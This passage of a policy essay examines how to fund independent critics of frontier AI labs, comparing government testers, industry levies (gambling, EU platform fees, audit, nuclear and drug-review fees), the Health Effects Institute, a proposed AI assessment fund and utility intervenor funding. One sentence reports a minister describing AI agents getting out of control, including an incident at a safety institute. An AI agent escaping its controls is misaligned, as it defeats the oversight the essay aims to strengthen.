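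Governments also buy AI. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons, Tom's Hardware reported, and a federal judge called the move "Orwellian". Two months later, another part of the government had a renegotiated agreement to test Anthropic's models. Those testers may have been fair, but if they had criticised Claude's constitution as too restrictive, Anthropic could reasonably have asked whether the criticism reflected their judgment as reviewers or the government's frustration as a customer.

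In Britain, the conflict comes more from promoting AI. In July 2026 the government moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and the adoption of AI in public services, according to the British Society for Immunology. A new AI taskforce, meant to unlock growth, sits next door in the prime minister's office (MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026)). In September the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that Britain should "seize that opportunity". In the same statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), he described incidents of AI agents getting out of control, including an accident at the institute that the institute, to its credit, reported itself.

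### Company money in public programmes

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, about a fifth of the project's first £27 million. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support it. OpenAI says it made the grant because no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and because it wants to support ideas from outside the labs.

Pooling the labs' money in a shared fund is much better than having a lab pay its reviewers directly, because a researcher who embarrasses OpenAI does not have to ask it for another contract. The labs' money is more likely to influence which subjects the fund covers than what researchers conclude. Labs can use better alignment techniques in their own products, so they have a reason to pay for that research even when it is critical. They have much less reason to pay people to attack their risk reports, and the fund's managers might never invite proposals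 for that work if they wanted the labs to keep giving. If the labs paid a compulsory levy to a research council instead, they could not stop paying when they disliked the subject.

The October budget package included a larger contribution. OpenAI and Anthropic are to supply a new government laboratory on biological threats with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, which is more than the extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute. The credits don't go to the institute, and they probably cost the labs less than their face value. Even so, a flagship project of the government that employs the institute's testers now depends on two of the companies they test. The same package gave another £60 million to a state fund that invests in British AI companies.

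### What public employment leaves unsolved

The AI Security Institute argues for outside evaluators on the grounds that they have no conflicts of interest, including over which risks to examine. It is right about fees. Civil servants and grant-holders have no lab fees at stake, so that term in the earlier inequality is zero and softening a report earns them nothing from the lab. The same is not true of Accenture or a licensed IVO.

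The institutes still need access to the labs' models, and a lab that dislikes a report can offer less access next time. Their directors also need ministers' approval. A reviewer who feared that an unwelcome report would cost a tenth of next year's budget would have the same reason to soften it as one who feared losing a client. Individual testers may hope for better-paid jobs at the labs, as METR's staff may.

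Grant-holders are safer from retaliation because their money comes through both a research council and a university, so a minister would have to interfere with both. But they lack access, and so far nobody has paid them specifically to look for faults in the labs' documents.

Parliament or Congress could bring the institutes closer to that level of protection by giving their directors fixed terms, setting multi-year budgets and requiring publication within a deadline. Putting the American centre into law would not do this unless the law also protected its reports. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims still rest on tests that companies run themselves or buy from suppliers they choose. If such a body spread its grants among several groups and let them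 publish without permission, a minister would have to silence all of them to suppress a finding.

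## Levies on industry

Reviewers funded by taxes depend on ministers for next year's budget. A levy, a compulsory charge on an industry for a set purpose, moves the cost to the companies that create the risk. The money still comes from the labs, as it does when Anthropic pays Accenture, but a lab that dislikes a report can't respond by paying less.

### How a levy works

A levy has four parts. The base is what the levy is charged on, such as revenue, and the rate is how much a company pays per unit of it. The collector bills the companies, and the spender decides who receives the money.

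Independence depends mainly on keeping the companies that fund the critics out of spending decisions. Suppose five labs each pay $20 million a year into a fund for outside critics. If the labs' representatives run the fund, they can drop a critic whose findings they dislike, just as a single client could, and no one lab has to take the blame. If an outside board runs it, and the labs must pay regardless of what the critics write, a critic has almost nothing to gain by softening a report.

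The choice of levy base matters less for independence. A levy with a bad base may fall on the wrong companies or raise too little money, but it does not give a lab control over its critics. The exception is a base that a company can easily avoid, because the body that spends the money might then treat that company leniently to keep it paying.

Governments also choose between fixing a levy's rate and fixing the budget it funds. Income from a fixed rate rises and falls with the industry, whereas under a fixed budget the regulator estimates its costs and then divides the bill among firms.

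### Britain's gambling levy

British gambling companies used to fund research on gambling harm through donations. Their licences required a contribution but set no minimum. The Gambling Act 2005 gave ministers the power to impose a levy instead, but they did not use it until April 2025.

Operators pay the levy on their gross gambling yield, the money they keep after paying out winnings but before paying running costs. Lewis Silkin's *Statutory levy and online slot stake limits to be introduced* (2024) gives rates from 0.1% to 1.1%, depending on how much harm each kind of gambling does and how much it costs to run. Online casinos pay the top rate, and bingo halls pay 0.2%. An online casino with a yield of £50 million pays £550,000, while a chain of bingo halls with the same yield pays £100,000.

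The culture ministry sets the levy's rates and the general direction of spending, and the industry's regulator, the Gambling Commission, collects the money. Half goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to UKRI for research, according to Racing Post's *Government confirms plans to introduce new £100 million levy on gambling operators*. The government said the industry would have no say in how the money was spent. An operator that doesn't pay can lose its licence, according to Public Gaming's *First statutory gambling levy invoices to be issued by UKGC this September*.

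The UK's gambling levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, ministers told Parliament (Hansard, 2025). That was more than the £90 million to £100 million a year forecast in CMS's *UK Government's 2025 Statutory Levy on Gambling Operators*. The research share is almost £24 million a year, slightly less than the £27 million the Alignment Project awarded in its first round.

Some public health researchers think the gambling industry can still influence the research. They told the British Medical Journal that the conflict-of-interest policies for a new research centre were too weak, according to Focus Gaming News' *British Gambling Commission to publish first invoices for new statutory levy*. Under the levy, gambling companies no longer choose who receives grants, but grant-holders could still consult for them or rely on them for data. A levy on AI labs would allow the same conflicts,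 so the council spending the money would need its own rules on side jobs and shareholdings.

### The European platform fee

The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms and search engines pay the European Commission's costs of supervising them. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI is therefore now subject to a supervisory levy, although the levy was designed for online services rather than frontier models.

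Each year the European Commission estimates its costs for the following year and divides them among services according to how many people in the EU use each one every month. It charged €54.8 million in 2025, and every company paid on time, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

The Act caps each company's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous year, so a company that made a loss pays nothing. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that Snapchat's owner had confirmed it would pay nothing. Meta objected that companies with losses escape the fee even if they have more users or make more work for regulators, according to Techzine's *X and Amazon pay approximately no supervisory fee for European DSA*. Meta wanted a smaller bill, but its objection has merit. OpenAI has lost billions of dollars in some years, and after such a year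 the cap would cut its fee to zero however many people used ChatGPT.

In September 2025, Meta and TikTok also won a challenge to how the Commission counted users. The EU General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) accepted that the Commission could apply one method to every service, using data from outside firms. But the court held that the method was so central to the fee that the Commission had to set it out in a delegated act, a type of regulation that the European Parliament or the member governments can block. The Commission had only attached it to each company's bill.

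The companies did not get their money back. The court found nothing wrong with the duty to pay, and it worried that refunds could leave the Commission unable to do its supervisory work. It kept the fees in force for up to 12 months after the judgment becomes final, while the Commission corrects the mistake.

MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026) reported in January that the Commission had appealed. By the end of March, eleven cases about the fees were before the EU courts. Some of the newer ones challenge the use of a whole corporate group's profits, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026). AI labs would probably sue over a levy too. Legislators could limit the damage by putting the formula in the law and requiring companies to pay while they sue.

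The Commission had more trouble spending the money than collecting it. It expected supervision to cost €58.2 million in 2025 but spent only €42.6 million, partly because it recruited staff later than planned. It will count the surplus towards its costs for 2027. A new fund for AI reviewers could easily have the same problem, since it would hire from a much smaller group of people.

### The American audit regulator

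Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) after Enron to oversee auditors. Most of its income comes from a support fee paid by listed companies and by broker-dealers, the firms that trade shares. The audit firms it inspects do not pay this fee, so they cannot withhold it. Listed companies as a group benefit from honest audits because investors are more willing to trust their accounts. The closest equivalent in AI would be a charge on large businesses that buy access to frontier models, since they would want to know about the models' faults.

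The PCAOB has had more trouble with the SEC, which oversees it. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) explains that the SEC must approve the PCAOB's budget and its fee, which by law cannot exceed the costs the PCAOB is allowed to recover. The PCAOB cut its 2026 budget by 9.4% after pressure from the SEC. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* reports that the fee fell from $375.9 million to $306 million and that the PCAOB expected to lose 47 staff, leaving 817. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said the fee "functions as a tax", according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*.

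These savings may have been sensible, but the levy did not protect the PCAOB from the people who approve its budget. The White House budget office also withheld $20.6 million under a general law on federal spending cuts, although companies, not taxpayers, fund the PCAOB.

A reserve would help a reviewer survive a hostile year, but a large one invites cuts to the levy. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks and charges them for it, is lowering its rates by 25% for 2027 after its surplus grew larger than it needed, according to Crowdfund Insider's *OCC Reduces Assessment Rates For National Banks And Federal Savings Associations* (2026). A law could avoid arguments about the size of the reserve by allowing a stated amount, such as one year's spending.

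### Nuclear fees

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must recover about 100% of its budget, apart from some excluded activities, from the companies it regulates, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026). Its budget for the 2026 financial year was $971.5 million. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees* reports that it had to recover $818.8 million of this after exclusions.

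About $631 million of that comes from annual fees, including $5.55 million for each operating power reactor, which the owner owes regardless of what inspectors find. The NRC expects to raise the other $188 million by charging for particular services, such as reviewing licence applications.

The standard rate for that work is $337 an hour, with a lower rate of $154 for some work on advanced reactors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *FY 2026 fees finalized, facility licensing reviews launched*. Hourly charges encourage applicants to submit clear documents, but also give them a reason to resist extra questions, since each one adds to the bill.

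Under the 2026 rule, applicants also know in advance the most they could pay. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) had argued that no law allowed the NRC to cap these fees. A cap helps a company plan, but if a review costs more than the cap, the regulator has to find the money elsewhere or stop asking questions. In AI, a cap would be most likely to cut short reviews of the most complicated systems. Paying reviewers from a fixed annual charge would avoid this, because a longer review would not cost the lab any more.

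Levies are also difficult when few organizations pay them. According to the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), the agency excluded more of the cost of regulating non-power facilities from its fees this year to keep that group's charges fair and stable. If five AI labs shared a fixed budget equally and one left, each remaining lab's bill would rise by 25%.

### The Health Effects Institute

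The Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston funds research on air pollution. Since 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the makers of cars and engines have shared its core costs, usually about half each. The manufacturers pay voluntarily, so this isn't a levy, but HEI separates its funders from its spending decisions unusually well. One committee of scientists chooses and oversees the research. A different committee reviews the results, and HEI publishes the reviewers' commentary alongside them, whichever side the findings favour.

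HEI's best-known case began with Harvard's Six Cities study, published in 1993, which followed about 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years. After the researchers adjusted for smoking and other factors, death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city, Steubenville, Ohio, than in the least polluted, Portage, Wisconsin.

The EPA relied on this work when it proposed strict limits on fine particles. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data, but Harvard would not release them because the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. Critics could therefore say the government was basing expensive rules on evidence nobody else could check.

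In 1997 Harvard asked HEI to arrange an independent reanalysis. HEI appointed an expert panel to oversee it and held a competition to choose the analysts, who were led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. They received the participants' records in confidence, then worked in two stages:

- They compared samples of the data with the original questionnaires and death certificates, and reran Harvard's calculations.
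- They tried other statistical methods and added factors that Harvard had left out, to see whether the result would disappear.

In 2000 they reported almost the same difference in death rates as Harvard had. Correcting the errors they found in the data barely changed the result. But they also found that the link between pollution and death was stronger among people with less education, and that in a larger study they reanalysed at the same time, sulphur dioxide was also associated with deaths.

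The carmakers had helped pay for HEI, which confirmed a finding likely to cost them money. The result was persuasive partly because HEI's two funders, the carmakers and the EPA, would have preferred different answers, so neither could easily dismiss it as the other's work. The political argument continued, however, and in 2018 the EPA proposed to restrict its own use of studies whose underlying data were not public.

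A similar institute for AI could examine a lab's confidential training records and tell the public whether they support a safety claim. It would need a second funder whose interests differ from the labs'. A government that promotes AI may not meet that condition, and some of the foundations most worried about AI get money from people who own shares in the labs.

The Harvard case also had two advantages that AI reviewers may lack. The researchers wanted the reanalysis because it was their best chance of answering the critics without breaking their promise. The result about air pollution was also still useful after three years, whereas an AI lab would have replaced its model several times in that period.

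### Drug-review fees

American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. In fiscal year 2026, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million. Companies cannot choose their reviewers, and they pay the same fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug. On those points alone, the arrangement looks safe.

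The industry's influence comes from the renewal process. The law expires every five years, next in September 2027. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with industry associations over the fees and what it will do in return, and it meets separately with patient and consumer groups. Fees now pay for most of the FDA's work on drug review, so the FDA would have to lay off reviewers if Congress let the law lapse. This gives the FDA a strong reason to reach a deal.

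The deals include deadlines for the FDA, whose main goals are to act on 90% of standard applications within 10 months and 90% of priority applications within six. Reviews took more than two years on average in the late 1980s, and the fees helped cut that to about a year by paying for more reviewers. Patients have clearly gained from getting effective drugs sooner.

Some of the decisions may have become worse. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that approvals clustered in the two months before a deadline. Drugs approved then had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons compared with drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate was very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8).

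FDA staff disputed some of the dates in the data, and the three researchers published corrections. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Neither study was an experiment. Difficult applications may take longest to review and also be the most likely to lead to safety problems later, which would produce some of the same pattern even if reviewers didn't rush.

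A 2021 study by Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li makes rushing a more plausible explanation. They found that approvals in several countries surged in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays, and that drugs approved at those times had more reported side effects. Difficult applications have no obvious reason to all be ready just before a holiday. The result also suggests that deadlines cause problems even when nobody has negotiated them with industry.

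The danger with an AI levy is that labs might agree to keep paying only if reviewers promise to finish within, say, 30 days of receiving a model. A reviewer who runs out of time will miss faults, so the labs would benefit even without asking for lenient findings. If the public wants a deadline, legislators should set it separately from the levy, and a reviewer who hasn't finished by then should be able to report that the work is incomplete.

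### The AI Assessment Fund

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that AI companies pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. The fund, rather than the companies, would select and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with input from industry and civil society. Assessors would have to meet set standards of competence and security, would rotate between companies, and would have a protected way to report interference.

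This is central assignment with a pooled budget, as in Gujarat. But Koivula and Tlaie do not propose compulsory payments. They suggest starting with money from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the leading AI companies. A company that disliked an assessment could therefore stop contributing, and the fund's managers would know that. The fund would also approve assessors' methods. If industry had much say in those approvals, it could rule out a kind of test it found awkward without objecting to a particular critic.

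In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie calculated that 0.05% would come to roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, because the leading companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion. Those figures soon became too low. Early in 2026, Alphabet told investors to expect capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion that year, Amazon about $200 billion and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Taking the middle of each range, the three would pay:

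- Alphabet: $90 million
- Amazon: $100 million
- Meta: $62.5 million

The three companies would together pay $252.5 million, before counting Microsoft or any other company. Some of their spending is unrelated to general-purpose AI. Amazon, for example, also builds warehouses. If only half of the spending counted, the three would pay about $126 million.

The American regulators' costs roughly indicate how many reviewers this would buy. The PCAOB's 2026 budget of $362.1 million is about $440,000 per employee, or $2.7 million for six. Six people each billing 1,500 hours a year at the NRC's standard rate would cost $3.0 million. AI researchers are expensive and need computing power, so $4 million a year is a reasonable guess for a six-person team like the ones METR sent to Anthropic and Apollo sent to OpenAI.

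At that price, $126 million would pay for 31 teams, or 186 people. There probably aren't that many qualified people available who don't work for a lab. The fund could start with a lower rate, or spend some of the money on training new reviewers and on grants to people who need no access, such as the philosopher looking for contradictions in Claude's constitution.

### What to charge

The sums above leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their computing power. When a lab rents, the owner of the data centre does the capital spending, so Koivula and Tlaie's formula would charge much of the levy to companies like Amazon and very little to two of the most important labs. Amazon might pass the cost on in its prices, but only roughly, and to all its customers.

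Companies that own data centres could also rearrange their finances to reduce what they owe under a levy on capital spending. In 2025 Meta put a large Louisiana data centre into a joint venture worth about $27 billion, 80% of which is held by funds managed by Blue Owl. Meta had other reasons to do this, but a levy would make such deals slightly more attractive.

A levy could instead be based on revenue or training compute (the number of calculations used to train models). The table compares two imaginary labs that each use 4 × 10²⁷ operations a year for training. The first belongs to a technology group, spends $150 billion on its own data centres and earns $10 billion from AI. The second rents data centres, has $1 billion of capital spending and earns $40 billion. The rates are also imaginary, apart from Koivula and Tlaie's 0.05%.

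| Base and rate | Lab that owns data centres | Lab that rents | An easy way to pay less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, 0.05% | $75 million | $0.5 million | Rent, or use a joint venture |
| AI revenue, 0.1% | $10 million | $40 million | Bundle AI with other products |
| Training compute, $5 million per 10²⁷ operations | $20 million | $20 million | Move work into computing that doesn't count as training |

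Revenue is the easiest of these to check for a company whose main business is AI, because accountants already audit it. AI revenue is much harder to measure at Google, which builds AI into its search engine, or at Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising. Revenue also doesn't reflect a model that a lab keeps for its own use. A lab could use such a model to speed up its research, which METR considered an important source of risk at Anthropic.

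Training compute tracks the development of powerful models more closely, but outsiders cannot see it, so the collector would have to rely on records from the labs and the companies that rent them chips. Labs also keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer calculations, which would shrink the levy without making the models safer. The amount owed would also depend on how training is defined. New York's AI law, for instance, determines which models it covers by counting the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, but it does not mention compute used to generate training data with another model.

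A better base would be everything a company spends on developing AI, including rented computing and researchers' pay. Labs could no longer avoid the charge by renting, and spending on models kept for internal use would still count. The FRONTIER Act already uses AI development spending to determine which companies need a verifier, so the government would have to define and measure it anyway. Companies could still label some of this spending as ordinary product work, but they would have to do so consistently in records that auditors could inspect.

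Fixing the budget would also be safer than fixing the rate. Capital spending has grown so fast that the fund in Koivula and Tlaie's plan could double in a year, and it could shrink just as fast if investors lost interest in AI. Suppose a board decided it needed 20 teams: three for each of five labs, and five more to repeat parts of the other teams' work and criticise the specifications. At $4 million each, they would cost $80 million a year. If the labs together spent $400 billion on AI development, the rate would be 0.02%. A lab that spent $100 billion would pay $20 million, and one that spent $10 billion would pay $2 million.

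### New York's charge on AI developers

New York has already passed a small levy on frontier AI. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must pay "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the law, and may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without paying. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the new office overseeing it has opened registration, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

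The payment clause doesn't explain how to calculate each company's share. The state could divide the cost equally or by revenue, and given the European cases, it would be wise to set the method in a formal regulation.

The money pays for the state office that receives safety and incident reports. The original bill would have required large developers to hire independent auditors, but legislators removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The charge appeared only in the final version. New York can therefore compel the labs to pay, but it has not used that power to fund adversarial review. Adding a fixed sum for outside critics to the annual charge would be a fairly small change to the law, though the state would have to keep its officials from choosing only critics they liked.

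### Renewal and lobbying

The drug fees show how companies can gain power over a regulator even when each payment is compulsory. The law behind the fees expires unless legislators renew it, so companies gain leverage whenever legislators are slow to act. The simplest defence is a levy law with no expiry date. Labs could still lobby for repeal, but they would have to persuade legislators to act. A permanent levy could become wasteful or outdated, so it should have regular public reviews, with payments continuing during them.

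The companies should still have the right to comment on the budget, because they know a lot about what reviews cost and no one else has as strong a reason to notice waste. But they should not be able to offer money in return for particular deadlines or methods, or for a promise to leave some subject alone.

With so few labs, one might also threaten to move abroad. That threat would not be very credible over a charge of 0.02%, which is tiny compared with the cost of moving researchers and data centres. It would be more credible if the lab objected to the reviews themselves, and changing the levy wouldn't address that objection.

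### Small firms

A flat fee is hardest on small companies, and even a percentage levy can hurt a business with thin profits. Independent bookmakers asked the British government for different treatment, but Racing Post's *Independent bookmakers face 'hammer blow' from new statutory levy on gambling operators* reports that they did not get it. The exemption described in Harris Hagan's *Gambling Commission publishes statutory levy guidance* covers only companies that would owe £10 or less.

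AI levies can exempt smaller companies far more generously, because a few companies do most of the spending. But a threshold like New York's creates a sudden jump in what developers owe: one with $499 million in revenue pays nothing, while one with $501 million pays a share of the bill. Charging only for revenue above the threshold would remove the jump. At 0.1% of revenue above $500 million, a company with $600 million would pay $100,000, and one with $20 billion would pay $19.5 million.

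A company exempt from the levy could still be reviewed. Some of the open models that nearly match closed ones at hacking come from companies that are small or based abroad, and a common fund financed by the large labs could pay critics to examine those models too. The large labs might call this unfair, but they would probably welcome scrutiny of their competitors.

### Legal limits

Congress would have to pass a law before an American agency could charge AI labs a levy to fund adversarial review. In 1974 the Supreme Court read the general law on agency fees narrowly, letting agencies charge companies for benefits they receive but leaving taxation to Congress. An agency would find it difficult to convince a judge that a critique of OpenAI's Model Spec benefits OpenAI.

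Recent Supreme Court decisions suggest that an industry levy would survive a legal challenge. In 2024 the Court allowed a consumer protection agency to draw its money from the Federal Reserve without a yearly vote in Congress. In 2025 it upheld charges on telephone companies that subsidise services for rural areas and poor households. Congress had left the regulator to set the rate, but the Court found that it had said clearly enough what the money was for.

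The First Amendment could be a bigger problem. In 2001 the Supreme Court struck down a compulsory charge on mushroom growers that funded mushroom advertising, because it forced them to pay for speech they disagreed with. A lab could argue that a levy makes it pay private critics to attack its own account of how AI should behave. In 2005 the court upheld a similar charge on beef producers because the government controlled the advertisements, which made them the government's own speech.

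That distinction creates a problem for adversarial review, because giving officials more control over what levy-funded critics write may make the levy safer in court but would make the critics less independent. Congress could reduce the legal risk by spending the levy on inspections and tests, which look more like ordinary regulation than advertising does, and using general taxation to fund essays that criticize a lab's constitution.

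## Paying opponents to contest a company's case

When a company asks a regulator for permission to do something, it brings lawyers and experts to argue its side. People who would argue the other side often can't afford to. Intervenor funding pays them to join the regulator's case as outside parties, called intervenors. The funded intervenors gain nothing if the company gets what it wants. The money usually comes from the company or its customers, but the company doesn't choose who receives it.

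Most experience with paying opponents is in electricity and gas. *Powering Participation* (Westbrook, Ung-Kono and colleagues, 2026) counts 13 American states with active programmes. The Environmental Defense Fund, which co-wrote the study, has an interest in praising the idea because it claims such payments itself, and it had nine claims pending in California in August 2026. The study is still frank about the failures.

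### California's utility programme

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides how much private utilities may charge. A utility that wants higher rates has to justify them in a proceeding much like a trial, with sworn testimony and cross-examination. Since 1981, groups that contest these cases have been able to claim their costs:

1. The group files a notice within 30 days of the first conference in the case, with its plans and estimated costs.
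2. It shows that it represents customers, usually households or small businesses, and that taking part would cause it significant financial hardship. A group can pass the hardship test if each member has little at stake compared with the cost of the case.
3. It contests the utility's case, for example by hiring an expert to testify.
4. Within 60 days of the final decision it submits a claim, with a timesheet for every hour.
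5. CPUC staff and a judge check the hours and rates, and whether the group made a "substantial contribution". The CPUC must rule within 75 days.
6. The utility pays within 30 days and, under the law reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Public Utilities Code* (2025), recovers every dollar from its customers within a year.

Customers therefore pay for both the utility's lawyers and its opponents through their bills, so the utility saves no money by facing a weaker opponent.

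A contribution counts as substantial only if the CPUC adopted at least one of the group's arguments or recommendations, according to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *SB 1474* (2024). This discourages people from joining a case just to repeat what others have said. But it also means the CPUC both judges a critic's argument and decides whether to pay for it. A critic who expects the CPUC to reject a sound objection has a reason to drop it in favor of one the CPUC is more likely to accept.

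The bill the committee was analysing would have paid groups whose arguments informed a decision, even if the CPUC rejected those arguments. It would also have granted any claim the CPUC failed to decide on time. The big utilities said it would encourage frivolous claims at customers' expense, and the bill died in committee in May 2024, as CalMatters' *SB 1474* (2024) records.

### Slow payment and the groups that can wait

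California awards $10 million to $15 million a year to those who contest utilities' cases, according to NARUC, the association of American utility regulators. The California State Auditor's *California Public Utilities Commission* (2013) describes one group that raised more than 60 issues in a rate case and received $784,000. The commission estimated that the group's work had saved customers $354 million.

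The worst problem is delay. The CPUC decided only 6% of claims on time from 2008 to 2012. On 3 August 2026, its *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026) listed 136 undecided claims worth about $19.8 million. Of these, 114 were more than 75 days old, and the oldest dated from January 2023.

One group told Westbrook and colleagues that it is paid an average of 30 months after a case starts. Some groups borrow while they wait, at 9% or 10% a year. Borrowing $200,000 at 10% for two years costs about $40,000, and the interest that the CPUC adds to late awards covers only a fraction of that. One group took its banker to meet a commissioner to show how bad the problem was. Awards cover only reasonable costs, so a group can lose money even if the CPUC accepts every hour it claimed.

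Groups also can't be sure how much of their claims will be paid. In March 2026 a CPUC judge proposed paying the Utility Consumers' Action Network $898,898 of the $1,943,712 it had claimed for its work on a gas rate case (Larsen, 2026, *Decision Granting Compensation to Utility Consumers' Action Network*). A large group can absorb a loss like that because it has other claims. The largest, The Utility Reform Network, works on about 100 cases a year and received $24.8 million of the $26.4 million it requested between 2020 and early 2024 (Sforza, *Ratepayers Spend Millions to Save Billions on Utilities*).

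As a result, the same few groups get most of the money, with ten receiving 84% of it over the five years the auditor examined. Awards are even more concentrated in California's separate programme for insurance rates, where Consumer Watchdog received 97% of them in 2025 (Araullo, *Consumer Watchdog received 97% of California intervenor fees in 2025, data shows*). The state's insurance commissioner, Ricardo Lara, wants to spread the money more widely and has passed on complaints about delay and a lack of transparency (Insurance Journal, *Consumer Group Got $1.4M Intervening in California Rate Filings, CDI Says*, 2026). He may be right, but his department awards the fees, and Consumer Watchdog is one of his fiercest critics.

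Paying opponents only after a decision also causes difficulty when a case ends without one. In 2011 AT&T gave up its attempt to buy T-Mobile while the CPUC was still reviewing it. The CPUC still paid the groups that had opposed the deal, and AT&T challenged the awards in *New Cingular Wireless PCS LLC v. Public Utilities Commission*. In 2016 the appeal court held that the CPUC could pay the groups for contributing to particular orders issued during the review, but could not pay them for nearly all of their work. Under the same rule, a critic whose objections persuaded an AI lab to withdraw a model might have trouble getting paid.

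### Paying in advance

Michigan awards its grants at the start. A five-member board appointed by the governor distributes about $2.1 million a year, which the utilities have to provide. None of the members has recent ties to a utility or to a group seeking money. A group receives up to 85% of its grant as it spends the money and the remaining 15% once the board has approved its final report, whether or not the group persuades the regulator of anything.

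In one case, the utility DTE asked to raise household electricity rates by 13.9%, two funded groups opposed the increase, and the regulator allowed 6.38%. The board's estimates of its own success may be too high, because it credits two groups with the same $124 million saving in another case, and the state's attorney general also has a budget for contesting these cases.

A group paid in advance may do poor work. Michigan's final 15% gives a group a reason to finish, but it could still write a weak report and keep the rest. The board can protect itself better by refusing that group's next application, provided its members can recognise weak work. That is easier in electricity pricing, where they see similar cases every year, than it would be in AI.

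Advance payment doesn't guarantee that anyone will apply. When Maine paid only at the end of a case, nobody applied. In July 2024 it launched a programme that commits the money early, and by May 2026 that programme had received one application.

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, which licenses nuclear plants, has offered participant funding since 2011. Local residents, Indigenous groups and campaigners can apply before a hearing, and an outside committee recommends how much each should get. Recipients have to make a submission, but their funding doesn't depend on whether the commission agrees with them. Licence holders cover the cost through their fees. The commission makes the final funding decision, so groups that think the commission is too lenient still have to apply to it for money.

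The US Environmental Protection Agency gives technical assistance grants to people who live near the worst toxic waste sites. A local group can initially receive up to $50,000 to hire an adviser, who explains the official studies and comments on the clean-up plan. The group normally must contribute a fifth of the total cost, which can include volunteers' time. It can't use the grant for lawsuits or to collect new samples, so if nobody tested a particular well, the adviser can point that out but can't test it. A similar grant could pay an engineer to read a system card for a group of users, but not to run new tests on the model.

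### New Mexico's Environmental Evaluation Group

These programmes mostly pay for one case or one site at a time. New Mexico instead had a critic that followed a single project for 26 years.

The US Department of Energy (DOE) built the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a repository 655 metres underground in the salt beds of south-eastern New Mexico. The repository holds waste from making nuclear weapons, including clothing and soil contaminated with plutonium, and federal standards require an assessment of its safety over 10,000 years. In 1978 New Mexico set up the Environmental Evaluation Group, a small team of scientists funded by the DOE, to check the department's work.

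The DOE funded the group but had little control over it. According to the Southwest Research and Information Center, which keeps an archive of the group's work, the DOE did not select the staff, decide which issues they studied or approve their reports before publication. The group published about 90 technical reports and distributed them for free.

The legal commitment to funding was weaker. In a 1981 agreement, the DOE promised only to "assist the State in obtaining the resources necessary" for an independent review. In 1988 Congress moved the group to the New Mexico Institute of Mining and Technology, a public university, and the DOE kept paying for it under a contract. Congress continued the arrangement in 1993.

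The group made its most important finding early, after the DOE declared in 1981 that it had studied the site well enough. The group disagreed and recommended deepening an existing borehole. The drillers hit pressurised brine at about 920 metres, below the salt layer that was to hold the waste. Such brine could carry radioactive material to the surface if someone later drilled through the repository. On the group's recommendation, the DOE moved the planned waste area 2 kilometres south. Neill and Chaturvedi concede in *Twenty Years of Independent Scientific Oversight of WIPP* that the brine seems to extend under the new location too, but say the rock there is less disturbed.

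The group also changed how the waste is shipped. In 1986 it reported that the DOE's rectangular shipping container lacked the two containment layers required for larger amounts of plutonium. The DOE argued for years that a second layer would mean smaller loads, more trips and more deaths in traffic accidents. It eventually switched to a cylinder with two layers, which cost less to make and let each shipment carry 42 drums instead of 36.

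For more than a decade the DOE also planned to put waste underground before it had shown that the repository met the safety standards. It called this an experiment or a demonstration. The group and other reviewers argued against the plan, and the DOE dropped it in 1993.

Neill and Chaturvedi worked for the group, so they had good reason to give it credit, and other reviewers deserve some of the credit for stopping the experiments. But the borehole is strong evidence that the group was useful. The DOE had said it knew enough, but the group had the standing to ask for more drilling, which showed that the DOE was wrong.

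### How the money stopped

In spring 2004 the DOE cut off the group's funding, blaming financial mismanagement by the group. The Las Vegas Sun's *Officials point to cuts in New Mexico's funding* (2004) reported that the group would have to close by the end of April.

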